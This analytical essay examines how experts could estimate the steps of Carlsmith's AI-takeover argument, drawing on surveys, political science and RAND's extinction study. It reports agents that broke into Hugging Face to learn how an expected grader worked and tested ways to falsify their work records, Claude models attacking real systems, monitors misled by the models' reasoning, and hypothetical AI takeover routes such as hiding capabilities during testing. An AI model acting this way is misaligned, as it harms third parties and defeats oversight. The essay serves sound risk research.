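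Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five imaginary cybersecurity experts, mainly because filling in all nine risk models with human experts would have taken too long. For the ransomware attack, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They compared the experts' estimates with one another and with the language model's, but had no outcomes to check them against, so nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth.

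### The odds that AI escapes human control

Specialists have also given probabilities for AI acting on its own. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Most had worked in government, but only 16% named cybersecurity as an area of expertise. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, so people especially interested in AI risk were probably more likely to take part.

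The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, and the answers overall clustered towards the two ends of the scale.

The survey question was whether AI will escape control. Link 5 in Carlsmith's chain already assumes misaligned AI, so the 33% is not an estimate of that link. Whether AI escapes control depends on how quickly it improves and how well companies train and supervise it, and former diplomats and army officers have no special record of predicting either.

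The wording may explain some of the spread. An AI agent that ignores its limits for a weekend and a system that nobody can ever switch off are both operating outside human control. Two people who agree on how likely each outcome is could reasonably answer 75% and 15% if the first was thinking of the agent and the second of permanent loss of control.

Another of the survey's questions gives a rough idea of what respondents thought would follow. About a quarter of them put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or more. Most gave lower figures, typically between 1% and 5%. Take a respondent who answered 33% to the question about control and 5% to the one about catastrophe. If A is loss of control and B is the catastrophe, then

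P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A) ≤ P(B) / P(A) = 0.05 / 0.33 ≈ 15%

So this respondent must think that if AI escapes control within ten years, there is at most a 15% chance that this leads to 10 million deaths by 2050. Their figure could be much lower, because some of the 5% presumably covers people misusing AI. This doesn't give an estimate for link 5 either, since an AI could disempower people without killing them, or do so after 2050. But it suggests that many respondents were picturing something milder than an AI takeover.

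Tkeshelashvili and colleagues came closest to asking for a conditional estimate. They asked whether operators could detect the problem, intervene and restore safe behaviour if an AI agent exceeded its limits. Respondents had to assume that an AI had already gone wrong, but they chose from a list of answers instead of giving a probability. The most common answer, chosen by 48%, was that it depends entirely on implementation, while another 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible. The most common answer suggests that the question needed more detail. A security specialist would want to know what the agent can access, who is monitoring it and whether it is trying to stay hidden.

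### AI agents that entered real systems

The survey closed on July 15, 2026. Six days later, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* followed on July 30. These were the first well-documented cases in which the attacker was an AI, and none of the survey's respondents could have read about them before answering.

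OpenAI ran a test in which each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at the company studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

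The agents' motive was strange by the standards of threat analysis. An estimated 30–40% of the test's tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they expected an automated grader to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this grader worked. OpenAI wasn't actually using such a grader, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

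An analyst who started by asking what was worth stealing from Hugging Face probably would not have predicted this attack, which was useless even for the agents' own purpose. Criminals also make mistakes about their targets, but analysts have seen enough criminals to know roughly what they are after.

The agents also cooperated in ways that a criminal gang would find difficult. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others persuaded agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part, although they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

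About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model, which fits the concern that copies of one system will tend to make similar decisions. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never found the message board. Wijk and colleagues also say that OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate with other agents in some settings, which may explain part of the agents' enthusiasm.

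The agents had partial equivalents of fatigue and fear. They didn't tire, but their budgets ran out. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The agents showed no fear of arrest, but they did expect the grader to catch them, and many responded by looking for ways to falsify the record of their work instead of giving up. About 7% of the records Wijk and colleagues examined contained small tests of such methods.

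People began responding before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents used an internal system so heavily that they caused an outage on July 4, and OpenAI investigated, replaced the system and restarted its tests on July 7. Agents were exchanging messages again the next day. Most of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

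Anthropic published an assessment in September of four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during security tests. The models were told to break into a fictional target and believed, or at least wrote, that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Each model worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt by any model to hide its actions and no goal beyond the assigned task. It identified two problems: a tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

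In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems installed, and then accessed a security company's database. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model stopped on its own once it realised its target was real, but in most reruns it kept going.

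Anthropic said in July that the models appeared to attack real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. By September it considered that explanation too generous and regretted relying so much on what the models had written about their own beliefs. A suspect's written reasoning for every step would be valuable to investigators of human crime. Anthropic's change of mind suggests that such reasoning is good evidence about an AI's motives, but that specialists can't take it at face value.

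### What the incidents mean for the chain

In these incidents, AI was something between a tool and an actor, because people chose the original task but the models chose real targets that nobody had intended. The OpenAI agents strayed further from their instructions, spending days on a shared project to deceive a grader. Nobody has found that any of these systems wanted power for its own sake or had plans that would outlast the test.

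The attack on Hugging Face still resembles Carlsmith's example of power-seeking, in which an electrical grid system hacks into extra computers, because these agents broke into another company's computers to improve their test results. Two of his reviewers, Ben Garfinkel and David Thorstad, had doubted that power would be useful to systems with many different goals. The agents had a very modest goal, so the attack is some evidence against those doubts. It would be stronger evidence if the test had not been about hacking.

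Link 4 requires deployed systems to do more than a trillion dollars of damage through misaligned power-seeking. The incidents are relevant to the kind of behaviour involved, but they did far less harm and happened in tests with the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. They also don't provide a base rate for deployed systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found seven runs in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 69 million, but most of the records came from settings where such a break-in was impossible or pointless. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, which Anthropic designed to provoke a break-in, the same model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

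Several features of the tests made an attack more likely. The models had instructions to hack something, many of OpenAI's tasks had no permitted solution, and the Claude models had wrongly been told that they had no internet access. This last mistake may not have been essential. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions. Test conditions can also make the danger look smaller, because developers keep detailed records of tests and can end them at will.

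The incidents are more useful for judging whether early warnings lead to repairs. The software engineer who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave link 4 a probability of only 10%, expecting such warnings to prevent serious failures. OpenAI responded to the outage on July 4, but it repaired the affected system without addressing the agents' inclination to misuse it. Anthropic's newer models did better in the simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, but they still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, down from 80%. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the METR and Redwood investigators called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

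The incidents are weak evidence about link 5, because the agents hardly resisted. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some apparently took it for a temporary fault and waited for the service to return. A defender can't infer from this how hard it would be to remove a system that had prepared for people trying to stop it. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

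On link 5, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected people to use AI systems to fight a misaligned one, and Carlsmith replied that the defending systems might be misaligned too. Some evidence bears on this dispute. Wijk and colleagues had far too many records to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, though that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have caught one. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. Anthropic's new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests.

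## What can political scientists say when one side of a conflict is not human?

Link 5 in Carlsmith's chain, the disempowerment of humanity, is partly about who would win a struggle for power. Political scientists study such struggles, so the matching proposal would assign them much of this link. The superforecasters' median estimate for it was 5%. Political scientists know the history of wars and coups, but their record of forecasting purely human conflicts gives some reason to doubt that they could improve on that estimate.

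### How well experts forecast politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of political experts and published it in 2005 as the book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), which he co-wrote, he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on topics such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, economic growth in emerging markets and the risk of conflict between states. Jason Collins's review, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, explains that each question usually had three possible outcomes (for example, a government loses, keeps or strengthens its position at the next election), and the expert divided ten points among them. The project ran for almost 20 years because Tetlock had to wait for the outcomes. The Journal of Accountancy gives a total of 82,361 questions, but this probably counts the three outcomes separately.

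Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination, which is how well they separated events that happened from events that didn't. On average they did little better than someone who gave all three outcomes the same chance, and simple statistical rules beat them. They also did about as well outside their specialty as within it. This result counts against the matching proposal, though even those forecasting outside their specialty were professionals who knew a lot about politics.

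Experts who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock called "foxes", did better than "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea. He asked experts in advance how likely an event would be if their own view of a situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Bayes' rule then determines how much they should change their minds once the outcome is known. Collins's notes on *Expert Political judgment* report that foxes made about 59% of the required change and hedgehogs 19%.

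In a 1998 study, Tetlock found that experts tended to reject claims that history nearly went another way if those claims threatened a favourite theory about the past. When one of their own forecasts had failed, they tended to accept such claims, because they could then say that the forecast had almost come true. Both tendencies were stronger among experts who liked simple, definite answers.

A conditional estimate about AI takeover also concerns events that haven't happened, so a scholar's theory could shape it in the same way. For example, a scholar who believes that nuclear deterrence is very stable may deny that the Cuban missile crisis came close to nuclear war, and so may see little risk from an AI system that tries to provoke one. Another scholar who thinks the world was lucky to escape war in that crisis could estimate a much higher risk from the same records. A coordinator could at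 least recruit scholars with rival theories.

### Why enemies usually have a deal available

Political science's theories may be more useful than its forecasts. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asks why wars happen even though they are destructive. Both sides would gain by agreeing beforehand on roughly the result they expect from fighting, because they would keep what the war would have destroyed.

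In his model, sides A and B both want a prize worth 1, such as a piece of territory. If they fight, A wins the prize with probability p, and A loses c_A and B loses c_B from the fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. They could instead agree to split the prize, with A getting x and B getting 1 − x. A prefers this deal to war if x is more than p − c_A, and B prefers it if x is less than p + c_B. Both sides prefer any x between those two values to war.

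Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6 and the fighting would destroy 0.1 of value for each side. Fighting is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both sides would prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. If A gets 0.6, for example, each side gets 0.1 more than it would expect from a war.

The costs in this model, c_A and c_B, are relative to what each side stands to gain. They are large when two states have little to win from each other, even if a war would do little damage. A side that cares a great deal about the prize has a low cost, though the war might destroy just as much.

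Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders may fail to reach a deal. First, each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has a reason to bluff about them to get better terms. Second, one side may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. He also considers a third explanation, that some prizes, such as a throne, can't be divided, but finds it less convincing because rulers can usually offer money or concessions on other issues. Robert Powell (2006) later argued that these cases are commitment problems too.

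Even scholars who accept Fearon's model can't easily use it to predict a particular war. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that the model's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### When A is an AI

The algebra does not require A to be human. In the table, A is an AI system and B is humanity, and the range of possible deals depends on the assumptions about A. All the figures are invented, and each side loses 0.1 by going to war except in the second row.

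| Assumption about A | Least share A accepts | Most B would give up | Deals that beat war for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins with probability 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| The same, but war costs A nothing | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| A thinks it wins with probability 0.9, B thinks 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | None |
| A wins with probability 0.6 and values a share x at only x² | 0.71 | 0.7 | None |
| A wins with probability 0.95 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 to 1 |

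An AI system with backup copies might lose very little in a war. This would halve the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, but not eliminate it, because war would still harm humanity.

In the third row, the two sides disagree about how strong the AI is. Fearon argues that fully rational opponents with the same information would agree on the odds, so this kind of disagreement must come from something that one side knows and the other doesn't. For example, the AI might have hidden its abilities during testing.

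The fourth row drops Fearon's assumption that neither side likes to gamble with the prize. The AI in this row values half the prize only a quarter as much as the whole, so it would rather fight for everything than accept a secure share. Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like this, since a ruler who keeps taking such gambles will eventually lose the state, though he names Hitler as a possible exception. Nobody has comparable evidence about misaligned AI systems.

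In the last row, the AI is so likely to win that humanity would give up at least 85% of the prize to avoid a war. Link 5 could come true through such a settlement, without any fighting. The model also takes the chance of victory as given, although estimating that chance is a large part of estimating link 5. A scholar of war could use the model to judge whether fighting is likely, but would need another source to estimate who would win.

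The commitment problem may be the most serious one for AI because an AI system's power could grow quickly. Suppose the prize is worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and each side still loses 0.1 by fighting. Whoever wins a war this year keeps the prize for both years. The AI would win with probability 0.2 this year and 0.8 next year. If humans attack this year, they can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5, and the AI can expect 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both would prefer a deal that gives humans 0.8 of the prize each year, because humans would then get 1.6 and the AI 0.4.

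But next year the AI could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 0.2, and humans could keep at most 0.3. Even if the AI gave them the entire prize this year, humans would end up with no more than 1.3, so they do better by attacking immediately. This can happen even if neither side is hostile or mistaken, and even if the AI sincerely intends to keep the deal but cannot prove it.

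The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to AI with broadly human capabilities. He expects both kinds of failure to be especially likely. People find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to interpret how they work, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. Sudden jumps in capability could make promises worthless, as in the example above. Humans and AIs may also lack shared "focal points", which are limits that each side expects the other to respect, such as a river used as a border. To address these problems, he proposes remedies that include better measurement, caps on improvements in capability, and AI systems that resemble humans more closely.

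These arguments show what a specialist would need to know, but they don't provide the figures. Scholars can estimate a state's likely losses in a war from past wars, and its reliability from the treaties it has kept or broken. But even the aims of a misaligned AI system are unclear, and they could be as strange as those of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use a different model to argue that the law affects the risk of conflict. Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. If the developer finds that the system has the wrong goals, it has good reason to turn the system off or retrain it. The system then has good reason to resist, which gives people more reason to stop it. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the two sides would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side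 does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

For example, suppose each side gets 3 points if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A side that attacks gets 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't attack, and 1 instead of 0 if the other does. Both sides therefore attack, and each gets 1.

A promise not to attack wouldn't solve this problem because nobody would be left to enforce it. Threatening an AI system with punishment wouldn't help much either if it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A system could then, for instance, trade a cancer cure for computing power. Ordinary courts can enforce small bargains like this, and each bargain makes both sides a little richer, so war would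 mean giving up all future trade.

If trade adds 5 to each side's payoff from peace in the example, peace is worth 8, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth only 4. But attacking is still the better response to an attack, so peace is the better choice only if the other side is more than 20% likely to be peaceful.

This depends heavily on how much humans have to offer. If trade adds only 0.5, peace is worth 3.5, attacking is worth 4, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Salib and Goldstein answer with the economic idea of comparative advantage: people may have useful things to sell even to an AI that is better at everything, for the same reason that a lawyer who types faster than a secretary may still employ one. This gives good reason to expect some gains from trade, but an AI could gain more by seizing people's land and power stations.

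Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of roughly human ability, within wide margins. They accept that a much more powerful system might need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from attacking them. That is a large exception when estimating link 5, because the most capable systems probably account for much of the risk. An AI that owned property could also use its earnings to become more powerful, which would bring back the commitment problem. Salib and Goldstein don't claim that these rights would remove the danger.

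If Salib and Goldstein are even partly right, a scholar asked about link 5 would need to know which laws to assume as well as what kind of AI. The scholar would have little other work to draw on. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a response to their article, observes that almost nobody else has formally modelled conflict between humans and AI systems. Salib is a law professor and Goldstein a philosopher, so neither comes from the discipline whose methods they borrow.

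### Coups

To estimate who would win, a political scientist would probably look for cases in which a small group took power from a much larger one. Coups are the best documented. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded.

That half is a poor estimate for link 5. Plotters mostly act when they think they can win, and those who give up early may never appear in the data. Most plotters also start with military rank and weapons. A coup captures one government, while link 5 requires the disempowerment of roughly all humanity. Twenty independent coups with a 50% chance each would all succeed only about once in a million tries. But if the same AI system were exploiting the same weakness in twenty countries, the attempts wouldn't be independent, and the chance that all of them succeed could be far higher.

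Coups depend on supporters. Naunihal Singh, who studied coup attempts in Ghana, describes them as coordination games in which soldiers try to join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore often seize a broadcasting station early to announce that they have already won. An AI system that controlled weapons directly might not need anyone to join it, in which case records of which officers backed past plots would be of little use. A system that had to act through people would still need them to obey, but it might impersonate their commanders to make them do so.

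Human plotters also risk prison or execution, which affects when they act. An AI system that risked only shutdown might wait much longer for a good opportunity, or act sooner to avoid being replaced. But humans would still decide whether to resist. Soldiers who can't tell who is in charge may hesitate whether the plotter is a general or a machine, and political scientists know a good deal about that hesitation.

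### Conquest by small forces

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, draws another comparison in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires, and Afonso de Albuquerque captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers and was heavily outnumbered, but he had largely carried out his plan by 1513. Kokotajlo uses these cases to argue that a group need not be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it can take over. He warns that he is not a historian and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI.

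Before reading further, he guessed in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that guns had mattered mostly because they shocked people who had never seen them, and that disease had helped Pizarro partly by setting off a civil war among the Incas. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that history books had taught him much more about the events but hadn't changed his overall view.

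The cases show that a small force can overthrow a much larger power, but not how often, because Kokotajlo chose three successes. A base rate would also have to include failures like Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition. He led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them are known to have reached Mexico.

Disease is a human feature of the American conquests, since the invaders carried infections to which they had more resistance than the people they attacked. An AI system would be immune, but it would have to obtain a pathogen deliberately, and whether it could is a question for biologists. Disease doesn't explain Afonso's conquests, but they were also the most limited of the cases. He captured ports and fortresses and didn't overthrow the region's large empires.

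Local allies made up about 98% of Cortés's army, so the conquest of the Aztecs was largely a war between peoples of the region, which a few hundred Spaniards joined and exploited. An AI system might similarly find allies by offering one government help against another. There are rivalries it could exploit. In a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 54% of security practitioners expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. But people may be more reluctant to ally with an AI than with foreigners, or may ally with one without realising it.

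The conquerors' aims also shaped the result. They wanted gold, tribute and labour, so they needed living subjects and often kept local rulers in place. An AI that could run mines and factories without people would have no such reason to keep them alive.

### Revolutions

Revolutionaries usually need far more supporters than plotters or conquerors. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to the larger number of people who join nonviolent campaigns, which makes soldiers and officials more likely to change sides.

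An AI system seems unlikely to lead a popular uprising openly, though it might secretly encourage one. Revolutions are more useful for judging whether an AI could stay in power. A human ruler depends on soldiers who obey, workers who turn up and officials who collect taxes, and many governments have fallen when enough of these people stopped cooperating. An AI system that still needed human workers would have the same weakness. If machines did the work and the fighting, a general strike would have no effect, and the 53% figure would not help estimate humanity's chances.

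Human rulers also grow old, and their possible heirs may fight one another or plot against them. An AI system doesn't have to die, which removes a common opportunity for change and makes permanent human disempowerment more plausible. It might still have a succession problem, because a more capable successor could have different aims. Nobody knows whether an AI could trust its successor more easily than a human ruler can trust an heir.

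### What surveys have asked

No published survey seems to have asked political scientists or scholars of international relations how likely takeover or loss of control would be under a stated premise about AI. The Teaching, Research and International Policy project at William & Mary could easily ask, since it polls American scholars of international relations two or three times a year, according to its *Snap Poll Methodology*. None of its polls appears to have included such a question.

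The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, came fairly close in 2026 when it surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that almost 70% expected AI companies to be the most powerful non-state actors, and 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to develop the most advanced AI. The questions in CFR's *AI Global Order Survey*, on matters such as relations between the United States and China and whether non-state actors would gain leverage, concern who will control AI and do not cover the possibility that nobody will control it.

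Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did ask about loss of control, but they asked security practitioners, and the question was unconditional. They also asked the same people how AI would reshape conflict, which is partly a question about AI as a tool. The largest group (32%) was unsure, while 23% expected new conflict between great powers, 19% expected more frequent regional conflicts, and 15% expected no significant change.

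*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* did use a conditional question, but its respondents were researchers in AI safety and governance. They assumed that an existential catastrophe involving AI had occurred and estimated the probability of five ways it could have happened. Link 5 is nearly the reverse, the probability of disempowerment given dangerous AI, which can't be calculated from the survey's answers alone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts even forecast the chance that a large economy slides into authoritarianism, a standard topic in political science.

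A survey of political scientists would probably get more useful answers about the human side of a conflict than about link 5 as a whole. For example, it could ask them to suppose that an unidentified attacker has disabled the military networks of five governments in one day, and to estimate the chance that those governments agree on a joint response within a week. Political scientists could draw on records of past crises and alliances to estimate this without knowing who the attacker was, just as biologists could estimate the spread of a virus without knowing who released it. The answer would still depend on whether the governments could communicate and whom they suspected, so the survey would have to specify both.

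## How far can known mechanisms stand in for missing precedents?

A specialist with no past cases to count may still know enough about physics, biology or logistics to rule out some outcomes. Nobody has fought a war against an AI system, but an engineer can say that such a system would need electricity and estimate how long its data centres would run if the supply failed. Astronomers reason similarly about asteroid impacts larger than any on record.

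This kind of reasoning often gives a *bound* on a link instead of an estimate. An estimate is a figure such as 5%. An upper bound is a figure that the probability can't exceed, and a lower bound is one that it can't fall below. Suppose that a misaligned AI could cause some harm B only by trying to. If A is the AI premise, then

P(B | A) = P(AI tries | A) × P(AI succeeds | A, and it tries)

If an engineer can show that an attempt would succeed at most 1% of the time, P(B | A) is at most 1%, whatever the AI's motives, which are the part of the problem that records of human behaviour help with least. But if an attempt might succeed 90% of the time, the bound is 90%, and somebody still has to estimate the motives.

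### Could an AI kill everyone?

The research organisation RAND took this approach in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, were sceptical about extinction by AI. They also doubted that the usual forecasts, which often put its probability by 2100 between 0 and 10%, were much use to policymakers. They set their scepticism aside and tried to work out in detail whether and how an AI could kill every human being, without asking whether it would try.

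The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". One convincing scenario would refute this, but failing to find one would not prove it, because the team examined only nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate. The word "conclusively" also sets a high standard, which a scenario with a 30% chance of killing everyone might not meet.

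The team thought that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, but this comparison proves little by itself, because less ash might still starve everyone.

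For disease, the starting point is simple arithmetic. If a pathogen infected all 8.2 billion people and killed 99.99% of them, the number of survivors would be

8,200,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 820,000

Vermeer says that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A pathogen would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity to leave only 5,000 people. It would also have to reach everyone, because if one person in a thousand stayed isolated, 8.2 million people would survive even a disease that killed everyone it infected. The team thought that engineered diseases could probably come close to 100% lethality, so it regarded isolated communities as the main obstacle to extinction.

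However, 820,000 survivors would be scattered. A city of a million people would have about a hundred left, in a world without working hospitals or power stations. The RAND report warns that such a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). The team couldn't determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction, and couldn't rule it out.

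The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer's team thought that people could survive warming from carbon dioxide, if necessary by moving to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the planet uninhabitable. The team calls this a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification of our hypothesis", but says AI's role in it is unclear. The main obstacles are producing the gases on such an enormous scale and hiding the production from governments.

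From these scenarios the team derived four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The objective could come from the AI itself or from a person using it as a tool. Vermeer believes that an AI missing any of the four would fail, but that someone could plausibly create one with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

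Necessary conditions like these give an upper bound. Suppose specialists put AI's chances of meeting the four conditions by some date at 60%, 50%, 70% and 20%, respectively. The chance that it meets all four can't be more than 20%, the smallest estimate. Multiplying the estimates gives 4.2%, but that is correct only if the conditions are independent, which they probably aren't. Without knowing how the conditions are related, an analyst can say only that the chance of meeting all four is between 0 and 20%.

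### Which limits apply to a more capable planner

Critics of the study object that an AI could take power without killing everyone. They cite the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly 0.013% of the country's population. The example somewhat understates the force involved, because the German army had already been fighting its way into the country for four days. But conquerors usually win by breaking their opponents' ability or will to resist. Once in control, an AI could pursue any other goals, including human extinction, at its own pace.

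This objection seems decisive for Carlsmith's link 5, which is about the disempowerment of humanity. Billions of people could survive disempowerment, so a limit on extinction doesn't also limit disempowerment. The four conditions also look different for an AI that already holds power. It would have less need to hide, would already control many of the physical systems, and could make people maintain its machines until it no longer needed their help.

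The critics also object that a future AI would not be limited to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. Even if all three were certain to fail, the probability of extinction would still depend on methods the team didn't consider. Similarly, a chess beginner who has an answer to every attack they can think of could still lose to a grandmaster who finds one they didn't foresee.

Some of RAND's limits hold however intelligent the AI is. It can't get more energy out of a warhead than the warhead contains, or infect a person whom no pathogen reaches. Such limits are a good defence of the method, but only some of RAND's limits are like this, and others depend on circumstances. The number of warheads is a fact about current arsenals. The world had more than five times as many in the mid-1980s, and an AI that controlled enough industry could build more. The difficulty of hiding a huge chemical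 industry depends on how closely governments are watching and how easily an AI can fool them, and a more capable planner would have an advantage there.

The narrow conclusions hold up better than the broad ones. Today's nuclear weapons probably couldn't kill everyone by themselves, whoever launched them, and a disease that spares one person in ten thousand leaves hundreds of thousands alive. Vermeer's broader conclusion, that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, is reasonable for a system about as capable as a large human organisation but much less secure for a far more capable one.

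The condition about objectives also needs qualifying. According to RAND's report, extinction would not be plausible in the three scenarios unless an actor intended it. That seems right, since those scenarios take a great deal of deliberate effort. But they don't cover extinction as a side effect. People have driven many species to extinction without meaning to, for example by clearing forests for farmland, and an AI that put the planet to some other use might do the same to people.

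The need for maintenance may be the most useful of the four conditions because engineers can study it directly. They can estimate how long power stations, chip factories and data centres would function without staff, and how that would change as robots improve. These estimates would help establish the earliest point at which an AI could do without its human workers. They would be less useful for assessing link 5, since an AI that needs workers can still coerce them.

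### Bacteria that nobody has made

Biologists recently faced a similar task when they assessed the risks of an organism that doesn't exist. Many biological molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) thought that scientists were probably at least a decade from being able to create one, and asked what would happen if they did.

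The group of 38 researchers included immunologists, ecologists and people who had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They reasoned from what biologists know about ordinary life. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they would probably respond weakly to mirror bacteria, whose molecules have reversed shapes. Experiments support this, since individual mirror proteins don't reliably trigger antibody production. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria would have trouble using many ordinary nutrients, but some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and common bacteria can grow on those alone.

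Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They gave no probability. Michael Kay, a biochemist in the group, said they didn't have enough information for a definitive estimate, in a statement quoted in IFLScience's *What Are Mirror Bacteria And Are They A Threat To Humanity*.

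Most of the group had been sceptical at first. *Biological risk from the mirror world* recounts that the biologist George Church, when asked about mirror pathogens in 2010, replied that they couldn't infect people. He later signed the warning. Mirror bacteria wouldn't fit closely with their host's molecules. That mismatch would weaken the host's defences, and bacteria regularly get into the body through small injuries anyway. An expert could easily think the danger small by considering only that many pathogens rely on a close fit. An argument from mechanisms can therefore be right about every mechanism it includes and still reach the wrong conclusion because it leaves one out. The same could be true of RAND's reassuring findings.

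The size of the effects is harder to work out than their direction. Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria would be worse at finding nutrients, but think freedom from predators might outweigh this. Known biology isn't enough to determine which effect is larger.

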